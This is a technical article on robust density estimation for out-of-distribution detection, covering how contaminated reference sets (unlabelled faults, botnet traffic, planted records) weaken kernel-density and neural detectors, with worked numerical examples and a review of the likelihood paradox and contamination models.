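# Robust density estimation with contaminated reference data for out-of-distribution detection

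## How a density-based detector works and how its reference set becomes contaminated

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike those that a machine-learning system normally handles. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists new kinds of object, unexpected environmental conditions and corrupted sensors as typical sources. A system can return a confident wrong answer on such inputs, so operators add a detector that flags them and passes them to a person or a fallback. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers use the term OOD only for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context within familiar ones. The broader definition suits a detector that does not use class labels, for which an OOD input is any input received in use that does not come from the distribution of normal inputs.

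A density-based detector needs only examples of normal inputs. This is useful because normal operation produces data continuously, while faults, frauds and attacks are too rare and varied for anyone to collect a representative sample in advance. The operator stores a sample of normal inputs, called the reference set, and uses it to estimate the density of normal inputs in each region of the input space. The detector flags any new input that falls in a low-density region.

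The reference set seldom contains only normal inputs. Points from the distribution of normal inputs are inliers, all other points are outliers, and the contamination share, ε, is the fraction of the reference set that is outliers. The goal of robust density estimation is to recover the density of the inliers even though ε is above zero and usually unknown. It uses robust estimators, whose results change little when outliers replace a limited share of the data.

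### From reference points to an alarm

Several methods can supply the density, from a single fitted bell curve to a neural network. The kernel density estimate (KDE) is the easiest to follow: put a small bump on every reference point and average the bumps. For *n* reference points X₁, …, Xₙ in *d* dimensions and the usual Gaussian bump, the formula, as Kim and Scott give it in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2011) apart from the letter for the bandwidth, is

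$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,h}\right)^{d}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-X_i\rVert^{2}}{2h^{2}}\right)$$

The bandwidth *h* sets the width of each bump. A bump falls to 61 per cent of its peak at a distance of *h* from its centre and to about 1 per cent at 3*h*, so a reference point adds almost nothing beyond that. A very small *h* makes the estimate spiky, so ordinary new inputs look unusual because they fall between the spikes. A very large *h* fills the gaps between separate groups of normal inputs, where a fault may lie. The formula gives every reference point the same weight, 1/*n*, whether or not it is an inlier.

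The anomaly score is minus the logarithm of the estimated density, s(x) = −log f̂(x), and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold λ. The logarithm turns very small densities into manageable numbers without changing how points are ranked. For example, a density of 10⁻⁷ becomes a score of about 16.

Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, point out that detection typically requires only ranking inputs correctly from more to less normal, not estimating their densities accurately. An estimate that is far off everywhere can therefore still make a good detector if it preserves this ranking. Errors in the ranking can also cause a detector to perform poorly even when the estimate is nearly right almost everywhere.

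At a given threshold λ, the detector's false-alarm rate is the share of inliers that it flags, and its detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Raising λ lowers both. Someone has to review every false alarm, so if a camera takes 200 pictures a day, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent means 20 needless reviews a day. The false-alarm rate in use can also differ from the intended one. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated on training data gave 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate across its test settings, and attributes the excess to drift, a change over time in the distribution of normal inputs.

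Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random inlier. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance performance is 0.5. Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. In practice, an operator must choose one, usually to keep false alarms rare, and a detector with a good AUROC may still perform poorly at that threshold.

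### Why the fitting set and the calibration set are separate

An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sets λ so that 1 per cent of a sample of inliers score above it. This sample needs to be separate from the points used to fit the density, because each fitting point's own bump makes its estimated density too high and its score too low. For example, with 1,000 points on a single axis and *h* = 0.3, a point's own bump adds 0.0013 to the estimate at that point, which caps its score at 6.6 however isolated it is. A new inlier whose nearest reference point is 1 unit away can score about 12, and one at 2 units about 29. A threshold set on the fitting points is therefore too low, and more than 1 per cent of new inliers will exceed it.

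The usual remedy is to split the reference set at random into a fitting set, used to estimate the density, and a calibration set, used to set the threshold. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) explain the procedure in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, using the example of a bank that checks new card payments against stored legitimate ones. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate requires all calibration points to be inliers and independent of the fitting data.

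In the bank's case, a few unnoticed frauds sit among the legitimate payments, and a random split puts some in the fitting set and some in the calibration set. Outliers in the fitting set raise the estimated density around themselves, so similar frauds score as more normal. Outliers in the calibration set mostly have high scores, which raises the threshold. Bashari and colleagues found that this usually causes fewer false alarms than intended and more missed outliers. Both effects can make the same fraud harder to detect.

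### How outliers get in

A reference set probably becomes contaminated most often when it is an operating log that nobody has labelled. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes a density-based detector fitted to such data from two plants where mirrors focus sunlight on a tower. Infrared cameras photograph the hot receiver at the top every one to five minutes. A neural network estimates the density of each image given the images before it, and the anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that density. The images came without labels because the plants' experts do not know every way a receiver can fail. The team therefore fitted the network on the assumption that most of the images were normal, and kept a much smaller labelled set for choosing thresholds and testing.

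The detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 at one plant and 0.919 at the other, and the team then ran it on five and six months of plant data. Nobody knows what share of the fitting images showed a fault, so the effect of contamination on these scores is also unknown. Patra and Ben Taieb give some idea of how large it could be. On simulated images modelled on a real solar plant, they tested a different detector, which forecasts each image and measures the error. Its AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.905 when they set ε to 10 per cent. Estievenart and colleagues found that a network fitted at one plant did worse at the other, so borrowing a cleaner reference set from elsewhere would not solve the problem.

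Machines also begin to fail before anyone records the fault. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) lists undetected early faults, imperfect maintenance logs, faulty sensors and communication dropouts among the sources of contamination in machine monitoring. Gradual wear is hard to label because it has no clear starting point. If the reference set includes early wear as normal, later wear stands out less.

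Labelling by hand reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Aqeel (2025), in *Towards Real Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Via Confident Meta Learning*, describes curating defect-free training images as slow and prone to human error and bias, and warns that even a few defective samples can lead a model to accept those defects as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list missing labels, misaligned event windows and careless merging of exported files as ways attack records can end up in an archive of normal operation. For example, if the recorded start of an attack is ten minutes late, the first ten minutes of the attack enter the archive as normal.

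Data from outside suppliers brings in the suppliers' mistakes. Researchers at the University of Granada recorded a medium-sized internet provider's traffic from March to June 2016 as training data, staged attacks in July and August for the test data, and published both as the UGR'16 dataset. A real botnet attack began in the last days of May. The training data included it as normal traffic, and it stayed unlabelled for several months, so anyone who downloaded the dataset during that time also got the unlabelled attack.

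Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets*, report how this affected Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of small neural networks that compress and rebuild each record. Kitsune detected 74 per cent of the staged botnet traffic after training on March and April, but only 1 per cent when May was added. The contamination was a real accident rather than a controlled experiment, and training on March alone gave only 4 per cent, so the detection rate also varies for other reasons. Kitsune also sets its threshold from a held-back part of the same training traffic, so the hidden attack may have spoiled the fit, the threshold or both. Detection of denial-of-service attacks and of one kind of port scan fell as well, which would be consistent with a higher threshold.

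Contamination is harder for the buyer of a finished detector to check than for a buyer of data, because the detector's training data may not be available to inspect at all. Patra and Ben Taieb developed their method for proprietary detectors with this limitation.

Attackers can also contaminate the reference set deliberately. An intruder with access to a plant's stored records, or a fraudster whose early payments pass as legitimate, can add points that make later inputs of the same kind look normal. By choosing where to place these points, an attacker can do more harm than the same number of accidental ones would.

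### How much contamination, and how much harm

Patra and Ben Taieb cite an analysis of 57 benchmark datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5 per cent, with nearly 70 per cent of the datasets below 10 per cent. Studies of contamination typically test values of ε between 0 and 20 per cent. These figures reflect how researchers build benchmarks more than how contaminated real archives are. A curated archive may well be less contaminated, though that may not help much.

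Ozbek and colleagues tested how very small shares of contamination affect detectors, using records from a water-treatment testbed that each contain 44 process readings. They fitted eleven detectors to normal records mixed with attack records numbering 1 to 10 per cent of the normal ones (an ε of about 1 to 9 per cent), and set every threshold on labelled data with no added contamination. They scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are genuine.

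| Detector | F1, clean fitting set | F1 at ε ≈ 1% (randomly chosen attack records) |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (density compared with that around the neighbours) | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.335 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 |
| Neural network on sequences | 0.881 | 0.440 |

The KDE was not among the eleven detectors. The most similar ones were the local outlier factor and the nearest-neighbour distance, which also score a point by the reference points immediately around it. Four detectors that summarise the data more coarsely, including principal component analysis, lost at most 0.068, but they started lower, between 0.73 and 0.81.

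The design of the test may explain part of the collapse. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so readings taken moments apart could end up in different sets. Some of the attack records added to the fitting set were therefore probably near-copies of attack records in the test set. This is the worst case for a method that relies on close neighbours, but it is realistic when a fault or an attack repeats.

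### A worked example

A one-dimensional example illustrates the mechanism with a reference set of 1,000 points. Of these, 950 are inliers from a standard normal distribution and 50 are outliers clustered around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so ε is 5 per cent. The KDE uses a Gaussian kernel with *h* = 0.3. For simplicity, all 1,000 points serve as the fitting set, and the threshold comes from a separate, clean calibration set.

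Averaging Gaussian bumps over a normal distribution gives another normal distribution, with the two variances added. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the sum of two weighted normal densities. The inliers contribute 0.95 times a normal density with variance 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, and the cluster contributes 0.05 times a normal density centered at 6 with variance 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

| Input | Expected density without the cluster | Expected density with the cluster | Score without | Score with |
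|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.363 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 0.0062 | 0.0058 | 5.09 | 5.14 |
| 6 | 0.000000026 | 0.063 | 17.5 | 2.76 |

With the cluster in place, the detector ranks 6 as more normal than 2, even though an inlier has about a one in 22 chance of lying at least 2 from 0 and about a one in 500 million chance of lying at least 6 from 0. The ranking is reversed because more bumps are centered near 6 than near 2. About 32 of the 950 inliers lie within one bandwidth of 2, whereas nearly all 50 outliers lie within one bandwidth of 6.

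Calibrating on the clean set for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives a threshold score of about 4.06. Inputs between roughly 5.5 and 6.5 score below this threshold and pass, so the detector catches practically none of the new inputs from the cluster's distribution. The AUROC alone would mislead a reader about this failure. It is still about 0.95 for these inputs, because most inliers lie near the centre and have densities above 0.063.

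The result depends on the bandwidth. With *h* = 1, the estimate at 6 falls to 0.020, compared with 0.099 at 2, and the detector flags 6 again. However, this bandwidth also blurs the estimate, which is nearly seven times too high at 3 even without contamination. If the inliers formed several separate groups, this blurring would hide any outliers between them.

The effect of contamination also depends on how the outliers are arranged. Here they are clustered in a small region, but contamination can also be diffuse, with outliers spread thinly over a wide one. If the same 50 outliers lay evenly between −10 and 10, the estimate at 6 would be about 0.0025, a score of 6.0, and the detector would still flag a point there. Diffuse outliers do harm by raising the estimate where it should be close to zero. Kim and Scott show this by adding 20 uniformly scattered points to 200 from a known two-dimensional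 density (an ε of 9 per cent). The KDE changes markedly in the low-density regions, where a detector's decision boundary lies.

Clustered anomalies may not always be worse than scattered ones. Donné and colleagues compared server machines in a monitoring dataset using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. Its performance tended to fall faster with rising contamination on machines whose anomalies were more spread out. The correlation was modest, at 0.40, and they treat it as a hint, but it is a reason not to judge a reference set by ε alone.

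In the example, the contaminated estimate is only 5 per cent below the clean one wherever inliers are at all common, so it is a good density estimate by most measures of average error. But a detector that uses it misses the one kind of outlier already in its data. This raises the questions of whether a stable density estimate makes a reliable detector and what happens when nobody notices that the reference set was corrupted. A plot of the 1,000 points on a single axis would clearly show the cluster, but nobody can plot an archive of thermal images that way.

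## Choosing what to estimate the density of

Even if a robust estimator recovered the inlier density exactly, a detector using it would miss any OOD input that falls where inliers are dense. It therefore makes sense to check first how well a detector would do with the exact density. It would do very well in the worked example, where the clean estimate gives the cluster at 6 a score of 17.5, against a threshold of about 4. It would do less well with images, text or hundreds of sensor readings, because these inputs can be unusual without having a low density.

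### Density depends on how the input is recorded

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone stretches the space in which the inputs lie. If *f* is a smooth invertible function that converts one way of recording an input into another, the density after the conversion is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much *f* expands volume around *x*. Density falls where *f* spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Converting metres to feet expands volume equally everywhere, so it doesn't change how inputs rank by density. Taking a logarithm can change the ranking, because it scales volume by different amounts in different places.

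Suppose that each *x* in the worked example is the natural logarithm of an electric current, and that a second engineer stores the current itself, eˣ. Both files hold the same information, but their densities differ. In the first file, the inlier density at *x* = −3 is 55 times lower than at *x* = 1. In the second, the density is 0.089 at both readings. If each engineer knows the exact density and sets a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector on the logarithm flags readings with *x* below −2.58 or above 2.58, while the detector on the current flags those with *x* below −4.33 or above 2.33. Only the detector on the logarithm catches a fault that lowers *x* to −4, although fewer than one inlier in 30,000 falls that low.

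Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make the density of every point equal to any chosen score. The original density must be positive throughout a convex space, and the score must be continuous and stay above some positive number. The change stretches a single coordinate by the old density divided by the desired score and leaves the others unchanged. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also preserve the distribution while swapping the densities of one inlier and one outlier. Converting the data to a standard normal distribution, as many neural density models do, therefore doesn't determine which points are unusual.

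One of their examples is an image of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is dark grey. The shades of black cover a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the whites do, so black and white pixels have the same density, about 0.001, while the grey ones have a density of 0.0001. A detector that uses the exact density flags only the grey pixels, which a viewer can hardly tell from black, and passes the white ones. This result is defensible, since the grey pixels are the rarest, but it isn't what the viewer would want.

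These proofs show that a bad representation exists. People rarely record data through a function built to mislead a detector, but ordinary processing also stretches space. Le Lan and Dinh mention camera tuning and image downsampling, whose effect on density few people check. One could also object that OOD inputs may fall where the true inlier density is exactly zero. It would then be zero in any coordinates, so the exact density would detect all of them. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the inputs makes the density positive everywhere.

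The ratio of the inlier density to the anomaly density is unchanged by any invertible change of coordinates, because the same Jacobian determinant appears in both densities and cancels. Using the ratio requires a guess at how the anomalies are distributed. The plain density score also makes such a guess, because it is equivalent to the ratio for anomalies spread evenly over the space. Choosing what to estimate the density of is therefore in effect choosing which anomalies to expect. For example, storing the logarithm of a current assumes that faults are equally likely in each doubling of the current. Storing the current itself assumes that faults are spread evenly over amperes, in which case very small currents would almost never come from a fault and the score gives little basis for flagging them.

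### In high dimensions the densest inputs are not the typical ones

The joint distribution of 1,000 independent, normally distributed sensor readings, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is densest at the origin, where every reading equals its average. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 away, nearly all of them between 29.5 and 33.7. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical sample, but the region around the origin has so little volume that samples practically never fall there. If all 1,000 sensors froze at their averages, a density-based detector would give the frozen readings the lowest possible anomaly score.

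Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose score is far from the average in either direction. Their test works on single inputs or batches, and its threshold is set using resampled held-out data. It would catch the frozen feed, because the score at the origin is 22 standard deviations below the average. But any input with an average score passes. For example, if one sensor reads 31.6 and the other 999 read exactly 0, the point is at the typical distance from the origin, so neither a low-density test nor a typicality test would flag it.

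Typicality also depends on what one measures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the origin looks typical if one checks the average of the readings instead of their distance from the origin. The usual formal definition of typicality uses the density, so it also depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Why image models gave house numbers a high density

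The best-known failure of density scores involves neural image models, where the estimated density of an input is called its likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps data to a standard normal distribution and computes density with the change-of-variables formula. They then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection, expecting low likelihoods.

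They found the opposite. New CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers took 2.39, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of 2³³⁰⁰. Two other types of model gave the same result. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood, so the failure occurred in only one direction.

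The 2018 paper attributed the result partly to the lower variance of house-number pixels, which places the images closer to the peak of the density. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding very faint noise to the house-number images. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet their likelihood dropped below that of CIFAR-10. Variance therefore can't be the main cause.

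The typicality argument fits the observation that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates a house number, even though it assigns house numbers high likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts that other researchers blamed errors in the estimated density, or low-level features, such as local texture, that many image collections share. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) complicates the case for estimation error. Some energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, give these outliers lower likelihoods, but the paper's experiments indicate that these models' densities can be inaccurate in the same regions.

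*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can assign high density to inputs it almost never generates. Its example is a three-dimensional model that puts nearly all its probability on a thin sheet and a tiny share δ on a thin thread far away. If both are ε thick, and the sheet's width and the thread's length are about σ, the thread is denser whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0005, the thread is twice as dense, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from it. Simple images resemble the thread because they have fewer ways to vary. Kamkari and colleagues therefore propose accepting an input only if its density is high and the model's samples also vary in enough directions around it.

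An argument from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, explains why the failure runs in one direction. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extend an earlier result that, for inliers *P*, OOD inputs *Q* and an exact model of *P*, reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

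Here *H* is entropy and the divergence D_KL measures how much *Q* differs from *P*. The left side should be positive for a density detector to work. It turns negative when the OOD inputs are so much less spread out than the inliers that the difference in entropy exceeds the divergence. Improving the fit cannot change that, because the fit is already exact.

The question is still open, but the latest evidence extends it beyond one pair of datasets. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several very different networks and found that nearly all of them assigned the highest densities to simple, smooth images. How well each image compresses as a JPEG had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by PixelCNN++ and 0.76 with the ranking by a diffusion model. DINOv2, a network that learns features without labels, was an exception on these small images but not on larger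 ones.

They then retrained Glow on a single complex photograph. Its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the ranking after training on the full set, although PixelCNN++ lost its ranking when retrained the same way. If a ranking barely depends on the training images, cleaning the reference set or using a robust estimator probably won't help much. The detector is also weak on very simple images, such as those from a covered lens or a dead camera, which an operator might most expect it to catch.

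*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes a correction that requires no retraining. It perturbs each input more strongly the less that input resembles a stored bank of normal inputs, which restores the expected order of likelihoods on standard benchmarks. The correction works even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored bank. That bank is itself a reference set that has to be kept free of contamination.

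By contrast, density works well as an anomaly score on tables of measurements. Kim and colleagues fitted a simple normalising flow to half the normal records, and no anomalies, in each of 47 tabular datasets. Its mean AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of 14 detectors, and the runner-up's was 0.836. It scored below chance on only one dataset, at 0.465, where most of the other detectors did too. The plain density score also beat the typicality test on every overall measure. Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings for the best average AUROC over these same datasets, so all the scores, including the competitors', are somewhat inflated.

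Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. When they reduced images to fewer independent components, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 photographs rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. This supports the idea that dimension matters, though 0.349 is still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

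### Estimating density on learned features

For images and text, the usual remedy is to estimate the density of features rather than of the raw input. Features are the list of numbers, also called an embedding, that a trained network computes from the input in one of its inner layers. In a typical design, *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a ResNet-18, a common image network, to turn each scan into a feature vector. A small normalising flow then learns the density of these vectors from normal scans. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses a diffusion model instead of the flow.

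Kim and colleagues also tested their flow on ready-made embeddings of images and text, where each dataset had its own normal and anomalous items. They compared the flow with six other neural detectors.

| Embedded data | AUROC of the flow's density | Best of six other neural detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| MVTec photographs of industrial products | 0.910 | 0.887 |
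| SVHN house numbers | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| AG News articles | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| 20 Newsgroups messages | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.501 | 0.540 |

The flow usually beats the alternatives, but it scores 0.95 on one embedding and only 0.58 on another. On film reviews, every detector is close to chance. The low scores are therefore probably due to embeddings that don't separate normal from anomalous items in a way these detectors can pick up, rather than to poor density estimation. The text results in particular suggest that an embedding from a good language model may not make unusual documents stand out.

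Training does not require a network to keep information that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart. The detector fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class and measured an input's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest one. Its AUROC was 0.537.

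Features can also retain information that is irrelevant to the anomalies and makes them harder to detect. To measure how much of the difference between normal and OOD images was recoverable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two using their features, with images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the hardest OOD set. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate more. The Mahalanobis detector did much worse than the linear classifier, largely because it gave weight to many irrelevant directions in feature space. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but finding them required the OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD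 set made detection of the others worse.

### The objection that density answers the wrong question

Li and colleagues draw a general conclusion from these failures. An operator wants to know how likely it is that an input is OOD. If a share π of the inputs in use is OOD and *p*(*x*) is the inlier density, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{inlier}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

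A density-based detector estimates only the denominator. In general, they argue, that reveals nothing about the ratio.

In their simplest example, the inliers follow a standard normal distribution and the OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 2. The exact inlier density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, a normal density centred far to the left, gives 0.921 because it ranks every input by how far to the right it lies. It does better only because the OOD inputs are centred to the right of the inliers. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while that of the exact density would still be 0.855.

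Their experiments with real features show the same conflict. They started with a density that fit ImageNet features well and gradually replaced its covariances with those of a spherical Gaussian. The fit worsened, but detection of the hardest OOD set steadily improved. A thought experiment suggests one reason. If a model learns 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat from equal numbers of dogs and cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so every dog looks more anomalous than every cat. Someone who wants to detect other species would do better to ignore breed.

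Density alone cannot guarantee detection, but it is more informative than the objection implies. Ranking by density and ranking by the odds agree whenever the inlier density varies much more than the OOD density. In the worked example, the clean estimate falls by a factor of about 15 million between 0 and 6, so density could rank those two inputs wrongly only if anomalies were more than 15 million times as dense at 0 as at 6. The tabular results of Kim and colleagues are consistent with this, since an uninformative score would not average 0.858 over 47 datasets. Disagreement between the two rankings matters most for anomalies close to the inliers, like the dogs among the cats, where the two densities are of similar size.

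Estimating the ratio directly requires examples of anomalies, and Li and colleagues show that these examples may not help detect different kinds of anomaly. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. It then classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This approach can therefore work for an operator who knows the likely faults, but one who is worried about unknown faults still needs density estimation or a similar method.

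### How much depends on the network behind the features

An operator who decides to estimate the density of features must also choose a network to compute them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested whether the most accurate network is a good choice. It compared 56 ResNet-50 models that were all trained on ImageNet and differ only in training method. It ran 21 detectors on each model against eight OOD datasets, which ranged from images similar to the training data to handwritten digits and synthetic sensor failures.

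More accurate models supported better detection up to 76 per cent accuracy, the level of the standard model, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so extra accuracy did not help on average, and it clearly harmed some detectors. The paper attributes this to modern training techniques such as blending pairs of images, which compress the feature space and push normal and OOD inputs closer together.

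The kind of OOD data accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of model and detector accounted for another 21 per cent, far more than either the model or the detector alone. A detector that does well on one network may therefore be mediocre on another with the same architecture and training data. Several leading methods had their best or nearly best results on the standard model, which their inventors had probably used to develop them.

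Of the 21 detectors, the closest to a KDE is the distance to the nearest neighbours in feature space, which is large where density is low. It performed fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.879. It was also less sensitive to the classifier's mistakes than the simplest common detector, which flags inputs when the classifier's top probability is low. That detector's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.677 when the normal images were ones the classifier had misclassified, whereas the nearest-neighbour score's fell only from 0.891 to 0.840. For heavily tuned networks, the paper recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics.

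These figures probably overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers tuned the adjustable ones on a validation set that included OOD images. The study also mainly covers one architecture, with a smaller check on another. Still, it gives operators a good reason to retest the detector whenever someone retrains the underlying network, even if the new network is more accurate.

### Dimension, sample size and a test on real anomalies

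The number of dimensions limits which estimators are possible at all. A KDE needs several reference points within a bandwidth or so of any place where inliers are common. For 1,000 clean inliers from a standard normal distribution and the bandwidth of the worked example, *h* = 0.3, the expected number within one bandwidth of the densest point falls quickly:

| Dimensions | Expected points within one bandwidth of the densest point |
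|---|---|
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000015 |

Widening the bandwidth to 1 in ten dimensions raises the last figure only to 0.17 and causes the blurring described earlier. A plain KDE on 1,000 points is realistic for a handful of measurements, but not for a 512-number embedding unless the data vary in only a few directions. A single normal distribution scales better, but in 512 dimensions it still requires estimating 131,328 variances and covariances. Normalising flows and nearest-neighbour distances are the other common choices, and contamination affects each of these estimators differently.

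Reducing the features to a few dimensions makes density estimation easier but may remove the direction in which a fault would show. The common practice of keeping the directions in which the inliers vary most is risky because a fault may show up in a measurement that normally varies little. Where engineers know which measurements respond to the faults they fear, a short list of those measurements is probably a better starting point than a large general-purpose embedding.

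The operator should then test the chosen features on the anomalies that matter, at the threshold they intend to use. Even a small set of examples helps. If the detector catches all of 30 independent examples of a fault, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate for that fault is above 90 per cent. The examples must not have been used to choose the features, because trying ten feature spaces on the same 30 examples and keeping the best will overstate the detection rate. To learn something about unforeseen faults, the operator can choose the features using some kinds of fault and test them on others. The test should also include blank images, readings from frozen sensors and other very simple inputs, since these are easy to make and density-based detectors tend to accept them as normal.

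This test is best run first with a detector fitted to a small, hand-checked sample. If that detector misses the fault, the most likely cause is the features, or else the sample is too small for the number of dimensions. A robust estimator will fix neither problem. If the detector catches the fault but misses it when fitted to the full reference set, contamination is the most likely cause.

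## Deciding how much contamination to assume and what it makes unrecoverable

If contamination is the likely reason that a detector misses a fault, the operator must decide how large ε might be and how the outliers might be arranged. The operator can't determine either from the reference set alone, and both limit how accurate any estimator can be, including robust ones.

### Accidents, planted points and an adversary who sees the data

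Most of the theory uses a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in the 1960s. Each reference point comes from the inlier density *f* with probability 1 − ε and from an outlier density *g* otherwise, so the points are independent draws from the mixture

$$p(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,f(x)+\varepsilon\,g(x)$$

*g* is unrestricted, and the number of outliers varies by chance. With 1,000 points and an ε of 5 per cent, there are usually between 36 and 64 outliers. This model suits errors that affect each record independently, such as random communication dropouts, but fits less well when contamination comes in runs, as it does with wear and botnet traffic.

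Other models fix the number of outliers and let an adversary choose them. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines two versions. An oblivious adversary picks ε*n* positions in the sample and their values before the clean points are drawn. The outliers can depend on one another but not on the clean points, which fits a block of attack records merged into an archive by mistake, or a fraudster who plants payments without seeing the bank's files. In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees all the clean points and then decides which to replace and with what. This fits an insider who can read and edit the archive. In an intermediate case, the adversary sees the clean points but can only add to them. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) identifies this case with data poisoning, and it fits someone who contributes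 records to a public dataset.

Under Huber's model, the mixture density is never below (1 − ε)*f*, so contamination can hide OOD inputs but can hardly make ordinary inputs look rare. A strong adversary can do both because it can also delete clean points. Given 1,000 clean points from the worked example's standard normal distribution, it can remove nearly every point above 1.64 by replacing 50 points. With *h* = 0.3, the density estimate at 2.5 then falls from 0.022 to about 0.0003, and the detector flags ordinary inputs there.

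The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the reference set secret is a useful defence. Canonne and colleagues proved that, in testing whether a high-dimensional normal distribution has mean zero, an adversary who sees the data can force the tester to use more samples than an oblivious adversary, who does not see it. Seeing the data gives no such advantage when the task is to estimate the mean.

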